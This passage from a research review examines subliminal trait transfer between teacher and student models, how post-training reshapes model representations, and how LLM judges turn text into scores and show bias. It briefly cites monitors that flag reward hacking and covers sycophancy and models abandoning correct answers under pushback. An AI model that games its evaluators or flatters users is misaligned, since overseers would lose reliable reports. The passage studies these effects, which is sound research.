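Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, found more mixed results. The student's activations shifted along the steering vector when that vector had given the teacher its trait, but not when an instruction had, even though the student still acquired the trait. Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of vector. Hadley and Gultepe took theirs from prompts like "Tell me about cats", whereas Blank and colleagues measured the shift that the instruction itself caused. But Hadley and Gultepe also tried and failed to train a steering vector directly on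 the instructed teacher's numbers. A single vector probably summarises the effect well in some models and set-ups, though Blank and colleagues don't claim that it explains the whole effect.

Hadley and Gultepe also added random noise to a model's weights, then used the noisy model as both teacher and student. The trait passed more strongly, by a factor of 1.9 in Gemma 2B and 1.3 in Llama 3.1 8B. Noise should have weakened the transfer if meaningful links between animals and numbers carried the trait. The result suggests that much of the transfer depends on accidental links in the weights, which would again make it stronger between a teacher and student that share them.

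### Transfer without a shared start

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested what the teacher and student need to have in common. In the language-model experiments above, a "shared start" meant that the student began as a copy of the teacher's pre-trained model. The term can also mean that both models had the same random weights before pre-training. Tang and colleagues studied this too, using small base models that differ in those weights, in the order of their training data, or in the text they were trained on.

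They compared each student's probability of naming the target animal with that of control students trained on numbers from a model without the trait. The table shows how often a student's probability was higher than every control's and, in those cases, by how much it typically exceeded its matched control's.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students (percentage points) |
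|---|---|---|
| **Pythia** | | |
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| **OLMo** | | |
| Same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| Same starting weights, different text | 37% | 2.1 |
| Different starting weights, same text | 48% | 3.4 |
| Both different | 37% | 2.5 |
| **Different size or family** | | |
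| Pythia 160M and 410M | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Every row has far more successes than chance would produce, so none of these shared properties is necessary. But the effect is much weaker between different models, and the medians exclude the students that failed to beat the controls. In Pythia, the strongest transfer between models tended to require long training that made the student worse at predicting text.

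Sharing the random starting weights helped in Pythia, but in OLMo it helped no more than sharing the training text did. In Pythia, a different data order cut the median gain from 35.3 points to 6.0. Pre-training evidently makes two models differ substantially even when they start from the same weights.

None of this contradicts the gradient argument, which shows that a shared start is enough to align the student's first step with the teacher's change, but not that it is necessary. The earlier failures to transfer traits between models are also weaker evidence than they seemed, because transfer depends heavily on how the student trains. In one of Feng and colleagues' experiments, a student that could change all its weights named cats 3% of the time, while one restricted to very simple updates did so 87% of the time. They also found that traits carried by numbers transferred between different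 base models, but only weakly.

These results may be compatible if a trait leaves several kinds of trace in the teacher's numbers. Most may depend on the particular weights of one network, so only a copy of that network responds to them strongly. A smaller part may depend on associations that many models learn from similar text. Tang and colleagues found that some of the signal lies simply in how often each number comes first in a list. When they replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers that preserved only those frequencies, the new lists still produced 40% to 92% of the original effect in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. A model with different weights could respond to such frequencies too, but in this test the teacher and student came from the same model, so it remains a guess that frequencies carry traits between different models.

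Tang and colleagues also trained students on the teacher's full next-token probabilities instead of the numbers it generated. A preference for bears then passed in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. This is easier to explain than transfer through numbers, because the probabilities can include those for animal names. In a variant that used only the teacher's most likely tokens, almost nothing passed from Pythia 160M to Pythia 410M once the researchers left out animal names. Feng and colleagues point out that when traits pass between models through ordinary prose, readers can often find faint traces of them in the text.

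Successful transfer between unrelated models is evidence that they respond in partly similar ways to the same data. It does not show that they share coordinates, because the student never receives the teacher's activations and training changes only the student's own weights. Overall similarity cannot fully explain transfer either, because CKA and the neighbour score are the same in both directions, while transfer can be stronger in one. Pythia 160M passed the preference for bears to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion parameters but picked up little from any of them.

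The weak transfer of animal preferences between different base models may not extend to skills. *Beyond Owls* (2026) tested whether a teacher could pass on the ability to count letters. A student from the teacher's own base model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, improved by up to 32.5 percentage points and reached 59.8% accuracy. A student from a different base model, Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B, scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control. It reached 80.9% when trained directly on letter counting. A developer who trains one model on another's outputs can therefore expect much less to transfer when the models are unrelated, but can't assume that nothing will.

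## What post-training changes in a model's geometry

Post-training can change a model's behaviour in at least three ways. It can move the direction that represents a concept. It can leave that direction in place but change how far along it the model's activations lie. Or it can leave the activations the same but change how later layers turn them into an answer. Only the first change makes the model's geometry incompatible with the old one. Assistants whose base models had similar manifolds may therefore still have compatible ones, even when companies post-train them on different examples and preferences.

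Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, put all three into one formula. For a single direction it comes to

probability of the behaviour = σ(g × (u·h − t)),

where h is the activation, u is the direction, t is a threshold, g is how strongly the later layers respond, and σ turns any number into a probability. In a made-up example, the behaviour is sycophancy, which means agreeing with whatever the user seems to believe, and g is 1 throughout.

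| What post-training changes | Direction u | Activation h | Threshold t | Probability of sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0) | (2, 1) | 1 | 73% |
| The direction moves | (0, 1) | (2, 1) | 1 | 50% |
| The activation shifts | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 1 | 50% |
| The readout changes | (1, 0) | (2, 1) | 2 | 50% |

The last three models behave identically on this input. A probe taken from the base model still points in the right direction in the third and fourth rows, but in the second row it measures something that no longer affects the behaviour.

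### How many directions a model uses

A cruder question is how many directions a model uses at all. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, answered it with the effective rank. Find the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most, and let pᵢ be the share of the total variation along the i-th one. Then

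effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

If four directions each carry a quarter of the variation, the effective rank is 4. If one carries 70% and the other three carry 10% each, it is about 2.6, and if one direction carries everything, it is 1.

The researchers measured the effective rank of the last layer's activations in OLMo 2 and Pythia, two families with public checkpoints from all stages of pre-training. Prediction error fell almost steadily, but the effective rank changed in three phases. It first collapsed, while the models produced repetitive text. It then grew two- to threefold, as the models' predictions came to match the frequencies of short phrases in the training text. In the third phase it shrank again, and most of the improvement on trivia questions came then.

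A small linear model went through the same phases. It first learned to separate common tokens. It had fewer dimensions than tokens, so it later had to fit the rare tokens into directions already in use, mostly the strongest ones. The final contraction disappeared when all tokens were equally common or when the model had enough dimensions for all of them.

Li and colleagues followed one model, Tülu 3.1 8B, through three stages of post-training. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, raised the effective rank. So did direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. Reinforcement learning with rewards for checkable answers lowered the rank. It also seems to have narrowed the range of solutions the model tries. With 16 attempts at each problem in a mathematics competition, the model did better after reinforcement learning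 than before it, but with 256 attempts it did worse.

This evidence covers a single sequence of stages, and it shows only a correlation between rank and behaviour. Effective rank also can't show whether two models are compatible. Rotating all of a model's activations doesn't change its effective rank, so two models can have the same effective rank and no directions in common, or use the same directions to different extents. The strongest directions also aren't the ones that matter most. Keeping only the ten strongest in OLMo 2 7B reduced its accuracy on science questions from 97% to 16%, while removing only those ten left it at 97%.

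### Moved directions or old ones reused

To see whether directions move, one has to pick a behaviour and follow its directions through training. Wang and colleagues chose sycophancy and the tendency to get stuck repeating the same text. For each behaviour they trained a simple classifier to pick out a few dozen feed-forward neurons whose activity predicts it, then found the main directions of variation among those neurons. They compared the directions before and after training with

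overlap = ‖UᵀV‖² / r,

where the columns of U and V are the r directions in each model. This is the average squared cosine of the angles between the two sets. It is 1 if both span the same space and 0 if they are perpendicular.

All the controlled runs started from Llama 3.1 8B. Some aimed to increase the behaviour and others to decrease it.

| Behaviour and aim | Overlap with base after supervised fine-tuning | Overlap with base after DPO |
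|---|---|---|
| More repetition | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Less repetition | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| More sycophancy | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Less sycophancy | 0.80 | 0.94 |

The average angle was 25 degrees after supervised fine-tuning and 8 degrees after DPO. Running DPO after supervised fine-tuning did not restore the original directions, and the final overlap with the base model was between 0.60 and 0.72. The researchers conclude that supervised fine-tuning tends to rewrite the geometry of a behaviour, while training on rewards mostly reweights the existing geometry.

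The difference in overlap is large and appears in all four comparisons, but DPO may have moved the directions less because it changed the behaviour less. The paper gives two behaviour scores for each run. For sycophancy, they were 0.37 and 0.47 after DPO meant to increase it, and 0.34 and 0.44 after DPO meant to decrease it, so the aim made little difference. After supervised fine-tuning, they were 0.89 and 0.65 in one case and 0.44 and 0.33 in the other. The repetition scores show a similar pattern. A fairer test would compare the two methods once they had changed the behaviour equally.

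"Rewriting" is also a strong word for what happened, because after supervised fine-tuning the base model's directions still separated examples with and without the behaviour 81% to 97% as well as the new model's own directions did. "Reweighting" is partly an inference from the directions' lack of movement. Wang and colleagues' measures of how far activations lie along the directions, and of how strongly the later layers respond, varied with the behaviour and the estimation method. DPO was the only reward-based method in these runs, so they don't cover reinforcement learning.

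Li and colleagues group DPO with supervised fine-tuning because both raise the effective rank, whereas Wang and colleagues group it with reinforcement learning. Both results can be right, because a model can spread its activations on web text over more directions while the few directions linked to sycophancy stay the same.

Wang and colleagues also compared the sycophancy directions of 23 public models, using a score based on the best linear match between two models. The score averaged 0.75 for a base model and its post-trained version, 0.63 for models in the same family and 0.48 for models from different families. Sets of randomly chosen neurons scored 0.22. So for sycophancy, a base model differs less, on average, from its post-trained version than from models in other families.

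### Swapping activations between a base model and its assistant

A base model and its post-trained version still share coordinates to a large extent. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) combined the lower layers of one version with the upper layers of the other, with no alignment map between them. He did this for OLMo 2 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B, using versions from before and after supervised fine-tuning. Every hybrid wrote fluent text, so the upper layers could use the other version's activations. Copying activations unchanged between separately trained models almost never works, as Zhou and colleagues' single-language models showed. It presumably works here because fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights and moves them only a little.

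Laubrock's main question was why a post-trained model answers differently if it still represents the same things. One of his tests used negated statements about geography, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." He compared what a probe could read from the activations at the end of the prompt with the model's own preference for "True" or "False". The score, d′, measures how well each separates true statements from false ones. Zero is chance, a negative score means true and false are reversed, and 4.54 is the maximum for this set.

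| Model | Answers, base | Answers, post-trained | Probe, base | Probe, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.10 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.34 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 3.80 | 4.54 | 4.31 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |

The truth was readable in every base model, but four of the six used it poorly in their answers. Post-training largely or completely fixed those answers. This looks like a pure change in readout, as in the fourth row of the made-up example. The Gemma base models seldom answered with either word, so their scores are less reliable.

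Laubrock also trained a probe on plain statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is in India", and applied it to negated ones. In the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, the probe ranked false negated statements above true ones, with scores of −1.28 and −1.43. It seems to have detected whether the city and the country belong together, regardless of the word "not". After supervised fine-tuning, the same kind of probe ranked them correctly, with scores of 0.69 and 3.05. The information was already available in the base models, but fine-tuning rearranged it so that plain and negated statements had more of a common direction for truth.

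Swapping activations at particular words gave a similar result. Laubrock replaced the base OLMo 2 model's layer 12 activations for the statement alone with those from the fine-tuned model, and the base model's answers recovered 82% of the improvement from fine-tuning. The base model's upper layers could use these activations correctly, so fine-tuning OLMo 2 had improved the representation of the statement more than its readout. In Apertus, the activations for the statement carried at most 23% of the improvement, and most of the improvement came from the activations for the answer instructions that follow the statement.

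Post-training can also make the readout worse. When the same six models had to tell human-written German texts from AI-written ones, probes again did well, but the models' answers were poor, and post-training lowered their average d′ by 0.34. OLMo 2's fine-tuning data may help explain why the tasks differ. Laubrock searched it and found 2,685 requests to judge whether a statement was true, but none to judge whether a person or an AI had written a text.

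For these texts he tested how well a probe transfers between a base model and its post-trained version. With activations from the words of the text itself, the probe lost at most 0.15 in d′ on average at any depth. With activations from the end of the prompt, where the model forms its answer, the average loss in the upper layers was 0.7 to 1.9. Some of the small losses on the text are hard to interpret because many of those probes were already close to the maximum score. But the probes for short chat messages were not close to the maximum, and they lost at most 0.16.

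He then tested whether training examples alone can redirect the readout, by fine-tuning the base version of OLMo 2 on 20,000 ordinary conversations and about 2,000 news articles labelled as human or AI. With correct labels, the model reached a d′ of 4.28 on new articles, compared with 0.13 with random labels. On chat messages, the model trained with correct labels did worse than chance, with a d′ of −0.58, because the features that mark AI writing in news mark human writing in chats. Probes on the words of the texts worked almost equally well before and after fine-tuning, so the labels changed how the model judged the texts while hardly changing how it represented them.

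### Emotions before and after post-training

Truth and authorship are single distinctions, but Jeong (2026), in *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, studied how 21 emotion categories are arranged relative to one another in models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters. For each emotion, he averaged the activations for short passages that describe someone feeling it, then subtracted the average over all 21 emotions. He calculated the cosine similarity between every pair of emotions and correlated the resulting tables between models.

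In five families, the base model's table correlated with the post-trained model's at 0.92 or more after rounding, with a high of 0.985 for Mistral 7B. Post-trained models from different families correlated at 0.74 to 0.92, and the base models at much the same levels. The assistants were therefore no less alike than their base models for these emotions, which is evidence against the idea that each company's post-training gives its assistant its own manifold.

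The exception was Gemma 3 1B, whose base and post-trained versions correlated at only 0.19. Jeong suggests that post-training reorganises a geometry only if pre-training left it immature. The base model's activations all pointed in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.997 between unrelated sentences, and its table correlated at only about 0.2 with that of every other model. But values in its deeper layers also overflowed at the precision he used, so these results may partly reflect a computing error. A rerun at higher precision would help to settle this.

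Rotating all the activations together doesn't change the cosines between them. A correlation of 0.985 therefore means that the emotions kept their arrangement relative to one another, but it doesn't show whether they kept their directions. Laubrock's swaps suggest a large rotation is unlikely, though he tested different models and content.

In *Whether, Not Which*, Keeman (2026) found more change in Llama 3 8B. The study used 80 texts that name an emotion and 96 short scenes that convey one without naming it, such as a table set for two beside an urn. A probe identified the emotion in the scenes almost equally well before and after post-training, scoring 0.988 in the base model and 0.981 in the post-trained one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But post-training changed which texts lay close together, as measured by a silhouette score, which is higher when items are closer to their own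 group than to other groups.

| Model | Grouping by emotion | Grouping by type of text |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, base | 0.044 | 0.117 |
| Llama 3 8B, post-trained | 0.091 | 0.066 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base | 0.089 | 0.072 |
| Gemma 2 9B, post-trained | 0.038 | 0.133 |

In the base version of Llama, texts that name an emotion were mostly close to each other, whatever the emotion was. After post-training, a text that names grief, for example, and a scene of grief were more likely to be neighbours. In Gemma, post-training made this less likely. Post-training evidently doesn't affect emotion geometry the same way in every model, and the result for Llama counts against Jeong's suggestion that it leaves the geometry of mature models unchanged.

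However, all of these silhouette scores are low, and Keeman calls this part of his work exploratory. When he tested whether scenes of the same emotion cluster across different topics, none of the 48 results remained significant after he corrected for the number of tests. The two papers are also compatible. Jeong's tables couldn't show a change in how different types of text are grouped, because he used one type of passage and averaged over all the passages for each emotion.

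Models with similar geometry can behave differently. Under repeated pushback from a user, the post-trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B gave up a correct answer in eight of Jeong's ten scenarios and Llama 3.2 3B did so in two, yet their emotion tables correlated at 0.81. Jeong infers that such differences come from how a model uses its representations. This is only one pair of models, and how firmly a model sticks to facts may have little to do with how it arranges emotions, so their geometry could differ in directions he didn't measure.

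The same caution applies to a toy experiment from October 2026, in which a single model developed different personas across 60 random seeds. It shows only that behaviour can diverge from a common starting point. The personas could have different geometries or be different uses of the same one.

### When a model reads its own text

Jeong and Keeman recorded activations while models read text they had not written. An assistant spends much of its time continuing text it has just written, which a base model never does during pre-training. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) found that post-trained models process their own text differently. They measured the entropy of a model's next-token probabilities, which is low when the model is confident and high when many tokens are plausible. Five assistants each read their own and the other four's answers to the same 20 questions,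 and each had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B had almost the same entropy on the post-trained version's answers as on those of other models.

The researchers used the developers' checkpoints of OLMo 3 32B to see when this difference arose. It was essentially absent in the base model. Supervised fine-tuning produced it only for text in the assistant's part of a conversation, DPO extended it to text in other positions, and reinforcement learning made it larger. So a stage that leaves the directions for sycophancy in place, as DPO did in Wang and colleagues' work, can still change how a model responds to its own writing.

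G. and Lindsey looked for a change in geometry using eight quantities related to entropy and to surprise, which is how improbable the model had considered a token that then appeared. For each quantity, they sorted the activations at layer 21 of Llama 3.1 70B by its value, divided them into bins, and averaged each bin. The averages form a curve from low values to high. The researchers then compared the base model's curves on web text with the post-trained model's curves, first on the same web text and then on its own replies.

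On web text, the two models' curves pointed in similar directions for seven of the eight quantities, with average cosine similarities between 0.33 and 0.74. The average for the eighth was 0.07. On the post-trained model's own replies, the average was negative for all eight, between −0.06 and −0.38. A direction for surprise taken from the base model would therefore be of some use in the post-trained model on web text, but misleading on its own replies.

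The second comparison changes the model, the kind of text and the chat format at once. The researchers therefore ran a control that kept the post-trained model and the chat format fixed, but replaced the model's replies with those of a small Qwen model. The directions for its own replies and for Qwen's were still nearly perpendicular, so the difference must come largely from the source of the text, or from something that varies with the source, such as how predictable the text is to the model.

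It is less clear whether the curves keep their shape when they rotate. In an appendix, G. and Lindsey report a CKA of at least 0.79 between the base model and the post-trained model on its own text for six of the eight quantities, and conclude that the curves mostly rotate without deforming. But their main text reports 0.2 to 0.5 for the same kind of comparison. Even the higher figures are weak evidence of a shared shape, because each curve consists of only a few dozen averages, and two smooth curves ordered by the same quantity will tend to have a high CKA.

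Some of the directions that turn may not matter for what the model writes. Pushing activations along the curve for entropy changed the output's entropy by only 0.04, over a range where a direction that controlled it would have changed it by about 0.93. Pushing them along the curve for surprise did change the output's entropy, in the expected direction.

These measurements cover only confidence and surprise in one model. Directions for other concepts, such as grief or truth, might also turn while the model writes, or they might stay where they are. We can't tell from Jeong's finding of stability, which was on other people's text, or from Laubrock's probes, because he read the models' answers off their probabilities and never had them write at length.

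## How a judge turns text into a label and where its own tuning enters

Developers usually make a judge by giving a post-trained assistant a scoring instruction. The changes post-training made to the assistant's directions, activations and readout remain when it reads another model's text, and they can affect the label at several points.

### From prompt to score

Suppose a judge rates the warmth of a short story from 1 to 10. Its input is a single string of text containing the instructions, a rubric naming the qualities to look for, and the story. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reproduces an influential early prompt for comparing two answers. Under that prompt, the judge must consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, ignore the answers' length and order, explain its choice briefly, and finish with a letter for the better answer.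 The prompt doesn't define or weight these qualities.

The judge processes this string like any other. If the instructions come first, the activations for the story can depend on what the judge has been told to look for. At the last position, the upper layers turn the activations into probabilities for the next token, which is the verdict.

Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, looked for the layer where a judge forms its verdict. They replaced a judge's activations at one layer with those from a run on altered input, and found the earliest layer at which this reliably flipped the verdict. In 41 judges, the median was 58% of the way up the network. But the model's own final scoring step could not recover the verdict from a layer's activations until 91% of the way up. Between those points, later layers can use the information that settles the verdict, but that step can't yet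 decode it. When judges scored a single answer against a rubric, the decision formed in the last tenth of the network.

*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a similar division. Different judging tasks share a small set of connections in the middle and later layers, and separate connections then produce each output format. A judge can therefore contradict itself when it must give a rating in one prompt and a category in another, even though the shared evaluation is stable. Disabling the shared connections destroyed the ability to judge but, except in Gemma 3, damaged factual knowledge less than disabling the same number of random connections.

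Finally, the developer's software turns the token into a score. It can take the number the judge wrote, or average the possible numbers, weighted by their probabilities. If the judge gives 6 a probability of 50%, 7 a probability of 40% and 8 a probability of 10%, the first method gives 6 and the second gives 6.6.

### Where tuning can change the result

Words such as "harmful" and "warm" have whatever meaning the judge's training gave them, and so does their relative importance. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, separated the two. They had 21 judges choose the better answer in about 50,000 pairs and also say which answer had more of each of 87 qualities. For each judge they then fitted

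probability of choosing answer A = σ(b + w·d),

where d lists the judge's comparisons on the 87 qualities, w is the weight it gives to each, b is a constant, and σ again converts the result to a probability. Even when two judges chose different winners, they agreed on 86% of the comparisons of single qualities. (This leaves out two judges whose comparisons depended heavily on the order of the answers.) One pair of answers about home workouts split 19 judges 8 to 11. All 19 found the same answer more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent opinion found the other one more insightful.

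The fitted weights were stable within each judge but correlated at only 0.61 between judges. Gemma 3 27B weighted empathy more than correctness, and Gemma 4 31B weighted following instructions more than correctness. The weights describe the judges' behaviour and not their internal computation, but they show that a rubric can name two qualities and still leave the trade-off between them to the judge.

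Despite the high average, judges also disagree somewhat about the qualities themselves. When they chose different winners, they agreed 64% of the time on which answer was more factually accurate and 91.5% of the time on which was more harmful. Even judges who agree on which answer is more harmful can define "harmful" differently and disagree on whether either answer deserves the label.

When a judge gives a numerical score, the label depends on the threshold. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) used judges to rate, from 0 to 10, whether a model was exploiting flaws in its own evaluation. The judges used different parts of the scale, so each needed its own threshold to keep the share of innocent answers flagged at 5%.

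Instructions can change scores more than the choice of judge does. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave seven judges the same answers and told them to be strict. The judges' average scores ranged from 5.27 for GPT-4.1 to 5.71 for Llama 3.1 8B. When the judges weren't told to be strict, the average was about 8.5 instead of about 5.5.

A threshold can also shift when the rule and the text stay the same. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues describe an AI answer that encouraged someone to give a 10-year-old melatonin for sleep. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that the answer broke a rule against regulated advice when that was the only rule in the prompt, but found no violation when the same rule appeared in a long list. Every model they tested became less consistent as the list grew, and when a verdict changed,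 it almost always became more lenient.

Familiar style may raise a score too. In *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, a judge scored critiques that experts considered nearly worthless, giving an average of 0.72 to the 58 written by models and 0.62 to the 42 written by people. It gave at least 0.9 to 29% of the model-written critiques and 10% of the human-written ones, but to none of them after fine-tuning. Most of the error was overrating bad critiques from either source. The extra 0.1 for model-written critiques could come from familiarity, or just from more polished prose.

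The last place the judge's own tuning enters is the wording of the verdict. In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) kept the text fixed and changed only how the judge had to express its assessment, for example by replacing "Is the proposed answer correct?" with "Is the proposed answer incorrect?"

1. Fit a probe w that separates correct from incorrect answers, using the judge's last-layer activations under the ordinary question.
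2. Run the same inputs under pairs of different instructions and subtract one activation from the other. These differences lie mostly along a few directions, typically about eight, which form the columns of a matrix E.
3. Remove those directions from the probe, which gives w − EEᵀw.

The original probe scored 0.815 under the ordinary question and 0.650 under the negated one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Under the negated question, the judge's own verdicts scored 0.665 and the cleaned probe scored 0.802. When the judge assessed whether a response was safe, cleaning raised the probe's score under negation from 0.480 to 0.891. The disruption appeared mainly in the later layers, after the assessment had become readable. Post-training that made a model more likely to write "Yes" than "No" could therefore change its labels without changing its assessment.

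### A harsh judge and a partial judge

A simple model of a score is

score = quality of the text + judge effect + judge–author interaction + noise.

In this formula, the judge effect is only the part of the judge's influence that is the same for every author. The interaction is the amount the judge adds or subtracts for a particular author.

In a made-up example, two models called Red and Blue each write a text and score both texts. Both texts deserve a 7, Red is a fair judge, and there is no noise.

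| Judge | Score for Red's text | Score for Blue's text |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 7 | 7 |
| Blue, if it is harsh | 5 | 5 |
| Blue, if it is partial | 5 | 7 |

If Blue is harsh, it takes two points off everything. The two texts still tie, but both fail if the pass mark is 6. If Blue is partial, it takes two points off Red's text only, so its own text wins.

Someone who sees only Blue's score for Red's text sees a 5 whether Blue is harsh or partial. Seeing Blue's score for its own text doesn't settle the matter, because they don't know what the texts deserve. A fair judge would also give Red's text a 5 and Blue's a 7 if Blue's were two points better, and a partial Blue would give both texts a 5, just as a harsh one would, if its own text deserved only a 5.

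A second judge helps. Take the gap between Blue's two scores and subtract the gap between Red's. Each text's quality appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and so does each judge effect, so only the interactions remain:

- harsh: (5 − 5) − (7 − 7) = 0
- partial: (7 − 5) − (7 − 7) = 2

The result of 2 shows that at least one judge is partial, but it doesn't show which one. The same four scores would arise if Blue were fair, Red's text deserved only a 5, and Red added two points to its own work. A result of zero wouldn't show that both judges are fair, because if both favoured Red by the same amount, the bias would cancel out and Red's text would just seem better than it is.

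Real scores are noisy, so one has to average over many texts. The interaction also needs careful interpretation, since a judge can favour an author without recognising it. A comment on *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations* gives an intuitive reason, which is that a judge in effect marks an answer by answering the question itself and comparing the two. Another copy of the same model tends to make the same mistakes, so the judge marks them as correct. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) points out that some measured self-preference may not depend on authorship at all, because judges are unreliable on questions they get wrong themselves.

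### Judges trained to have different characters

The most direct way to test whether a judge's tuning affects its labels is to vary the tuning and keep the texts fixed. Garg (2026) did this in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, using stories as the texts and models trained to have different characters as the judges.

One way to train a character, described by the newsletter Interconnects, starts with a teacher model that reads a written description of a persona and answers questions in that style. Developers then use DPO to train another model to favour those answers over ones written without the description. In a second stage, they train that model on reflections it has written about itself. Neither stage trains the model to mark stories, so any effect on its marking is a side effect.

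Garg found that a judge's character changed the scores it gave to identical stories. Judges favoured stories from their own character or model family only slightly, and sharing a family with the author did not help a judge recognise the author's character. In terms of the formula, character had a clear judge effect and only a small interaction. A developer who picks a judge from another family to avoid favouritism would therefore still get scores affected by that judge's character. The effect may well be smaller on tasks that leave less room for taste, such as marking arithmetic.

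A judge projects in the plain sense that its training affects what it reports about someone else's text. The judge reads only the text, so this can happen without access to the author's activations and without any mismatch of coordinates. Two judges could share every axis with each other and with the author, and one could still score the text lower because its last layers favour an 8 only when there are more signs of warmth.

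### Directions that shift a judge's scores

Garg's experiment links training to scores. Xu and colleagues studied the link between a judge's activations and its scores by adding cues unrelated to quality to an answer. A note that 87% of reviewers had found the answer unhelpful lowered Llama 3.1 8B's scores by an average of 1.56 points. Across all seven judges, unfavourable cues lowered scores by an average of 0.36 to 0.94 points. Favourable cues mostly had little effect, and some lowered scores, including a note that most reviewers had liked the answer.

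To find a direction for each bias, the researchers took cases where the cue had clearly moved the score and compared the judge's activations with and without the cue. Adding the direction as a steering vector while the judge read a clean answer reproduced the biased score, and subtracting it while the judge read an answer with the cue brought the score close to normal. Random directions of the same length had less than about a tenth of the effect. A direction taken from a different bias had less than half the effect of the matching direction but far more than a random one, so the biases overlap rather than being a single general tendency to give lower scores.

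This is good evidence that a judge's geometry can affect its scores even when the text stays the same. Xu and colleagues note that the directions are sufficient to shift scores, but that the judge may normally reach a biased score through a different mechanism. Because they changed the judge's activations and not its training, the experiment can't show whether post-training created the directions.

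### Preferences that the verdict fails to show

Mukherjee and Sitaram asked whether a judge that gives a wrong verdict lacks the information for a right one. They used LLMBar, a set of paired answers in which the answer that looks better on the surface is worse. The verdicts of 50 judges agreed with human labels only 45.6% of the time, even when the researchers showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results. A probe trained on the same judges' activations agreed 84.6% of the time.

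Much of that gap could come from answer length, since always choosing the shorter answer gives 79.9% on this set and a probe can learn to do that. The researchers therefore removed the influence of length, position and other measured surface features. The probe's agreement fell to 68.6%, a much smaller advantage but still well above the 50.7% it reached with shuffled labels.

The advantage varies by task. Over eight benchmarks, a simpler probe improved on the raw verdict by an average of 12 percentage points, and on the verdict averaged over both orders by 7. It gave no advantage on two tasks where judges scored one answer at a time against a rubric. The probe learned from human labels, so its success shows that one can predict people's preferences from the activations, but not that the judges "knew" the right answer. Mukherjee and Sitaram treat it as a separate claim that the judge used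 this information to reach its verdict, and they did not establish that claim.

The benchmark *JudgeBreak* makes a similar comparison in 95 settings, including creative writing, summaries and safety. Probes on the activations of Qwen3-32B picked the better text 78.1% of the time on average, compared with 70.1% for the best external judge. The external judges included GPT-5.4 and reward models, which developers train to predict how much people will like a text. On creative writing rated by experts, the probes scored 96% and the reward models 11% to 15%.

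A score of 11% is far below the 50% expected from guessing. The reward models could tell the texts apart very well but preferred the worse ones, and reversing their verdicts would have made them right at least 85% of the time. *JudgeBreak* suggests that training on people's preferences can produce a model whose preferences are opposed to those of experts. This is one of the clearest signs that a judge's tuning affects its labels, though a single surface feature that separates good from bad texts in that collection could also produce such a consistent reversal. Where the human annotators disagreed about quality, every method did little better than chance, scoring at most 57% on two sets of such data, perhaps because there was no common standard for a probe to recover.

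None of these results requires a judge to represent its own texts in a special way. Jang and colleagues fitted a probe for correctness on a judge's own answers and applied it to another model's answers. It scored within 0.009 of a probe fitted on the other model's answers, so the judge apparently represents correctness along much the same direction whoever wrote the text. The judge could still favor its own answers by placing them all slightly further along that direction. This would raise their marks without changing the probe's score, which measures only how well the probe ranks answers from one author at a time.

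### Neutral when answering, partisan when judging

Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) found in *Arbiters of Ambivalence* that a model's own opinion can be a misleading guide to its leanings as a judge. They collected questions on which people disagree from ten datasets, such as whether a large social circle is better than a few close friends. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, first answered the questions themselves, with a neutral answer as one of the options. For each question, the models then judged a pair of short arguments, one for each side, written by another copy of the same model.

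The models were fairly neutral when they answered but took sides much more often as judges, even though they could choose a tie and the researchers alternated the order of the two sides. The same happened when the judges scored each argument separately.

Radharapu and colleagues found that the judges gave most weight to the quality of the reasoning and presentation. When the researchers replaced the arguments with single words such as "Yes" and "No", GPT-4o gave both sides very low scores and became extremely neutral. A preference for one side may therefore mean only that the judge found that side's argument better written, not that it has a hidden opinion about friendship. But if a developer uses these verdicts as training labels, the next model still learns to favour that side.

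## How much judges favour their own outputs and those of related models

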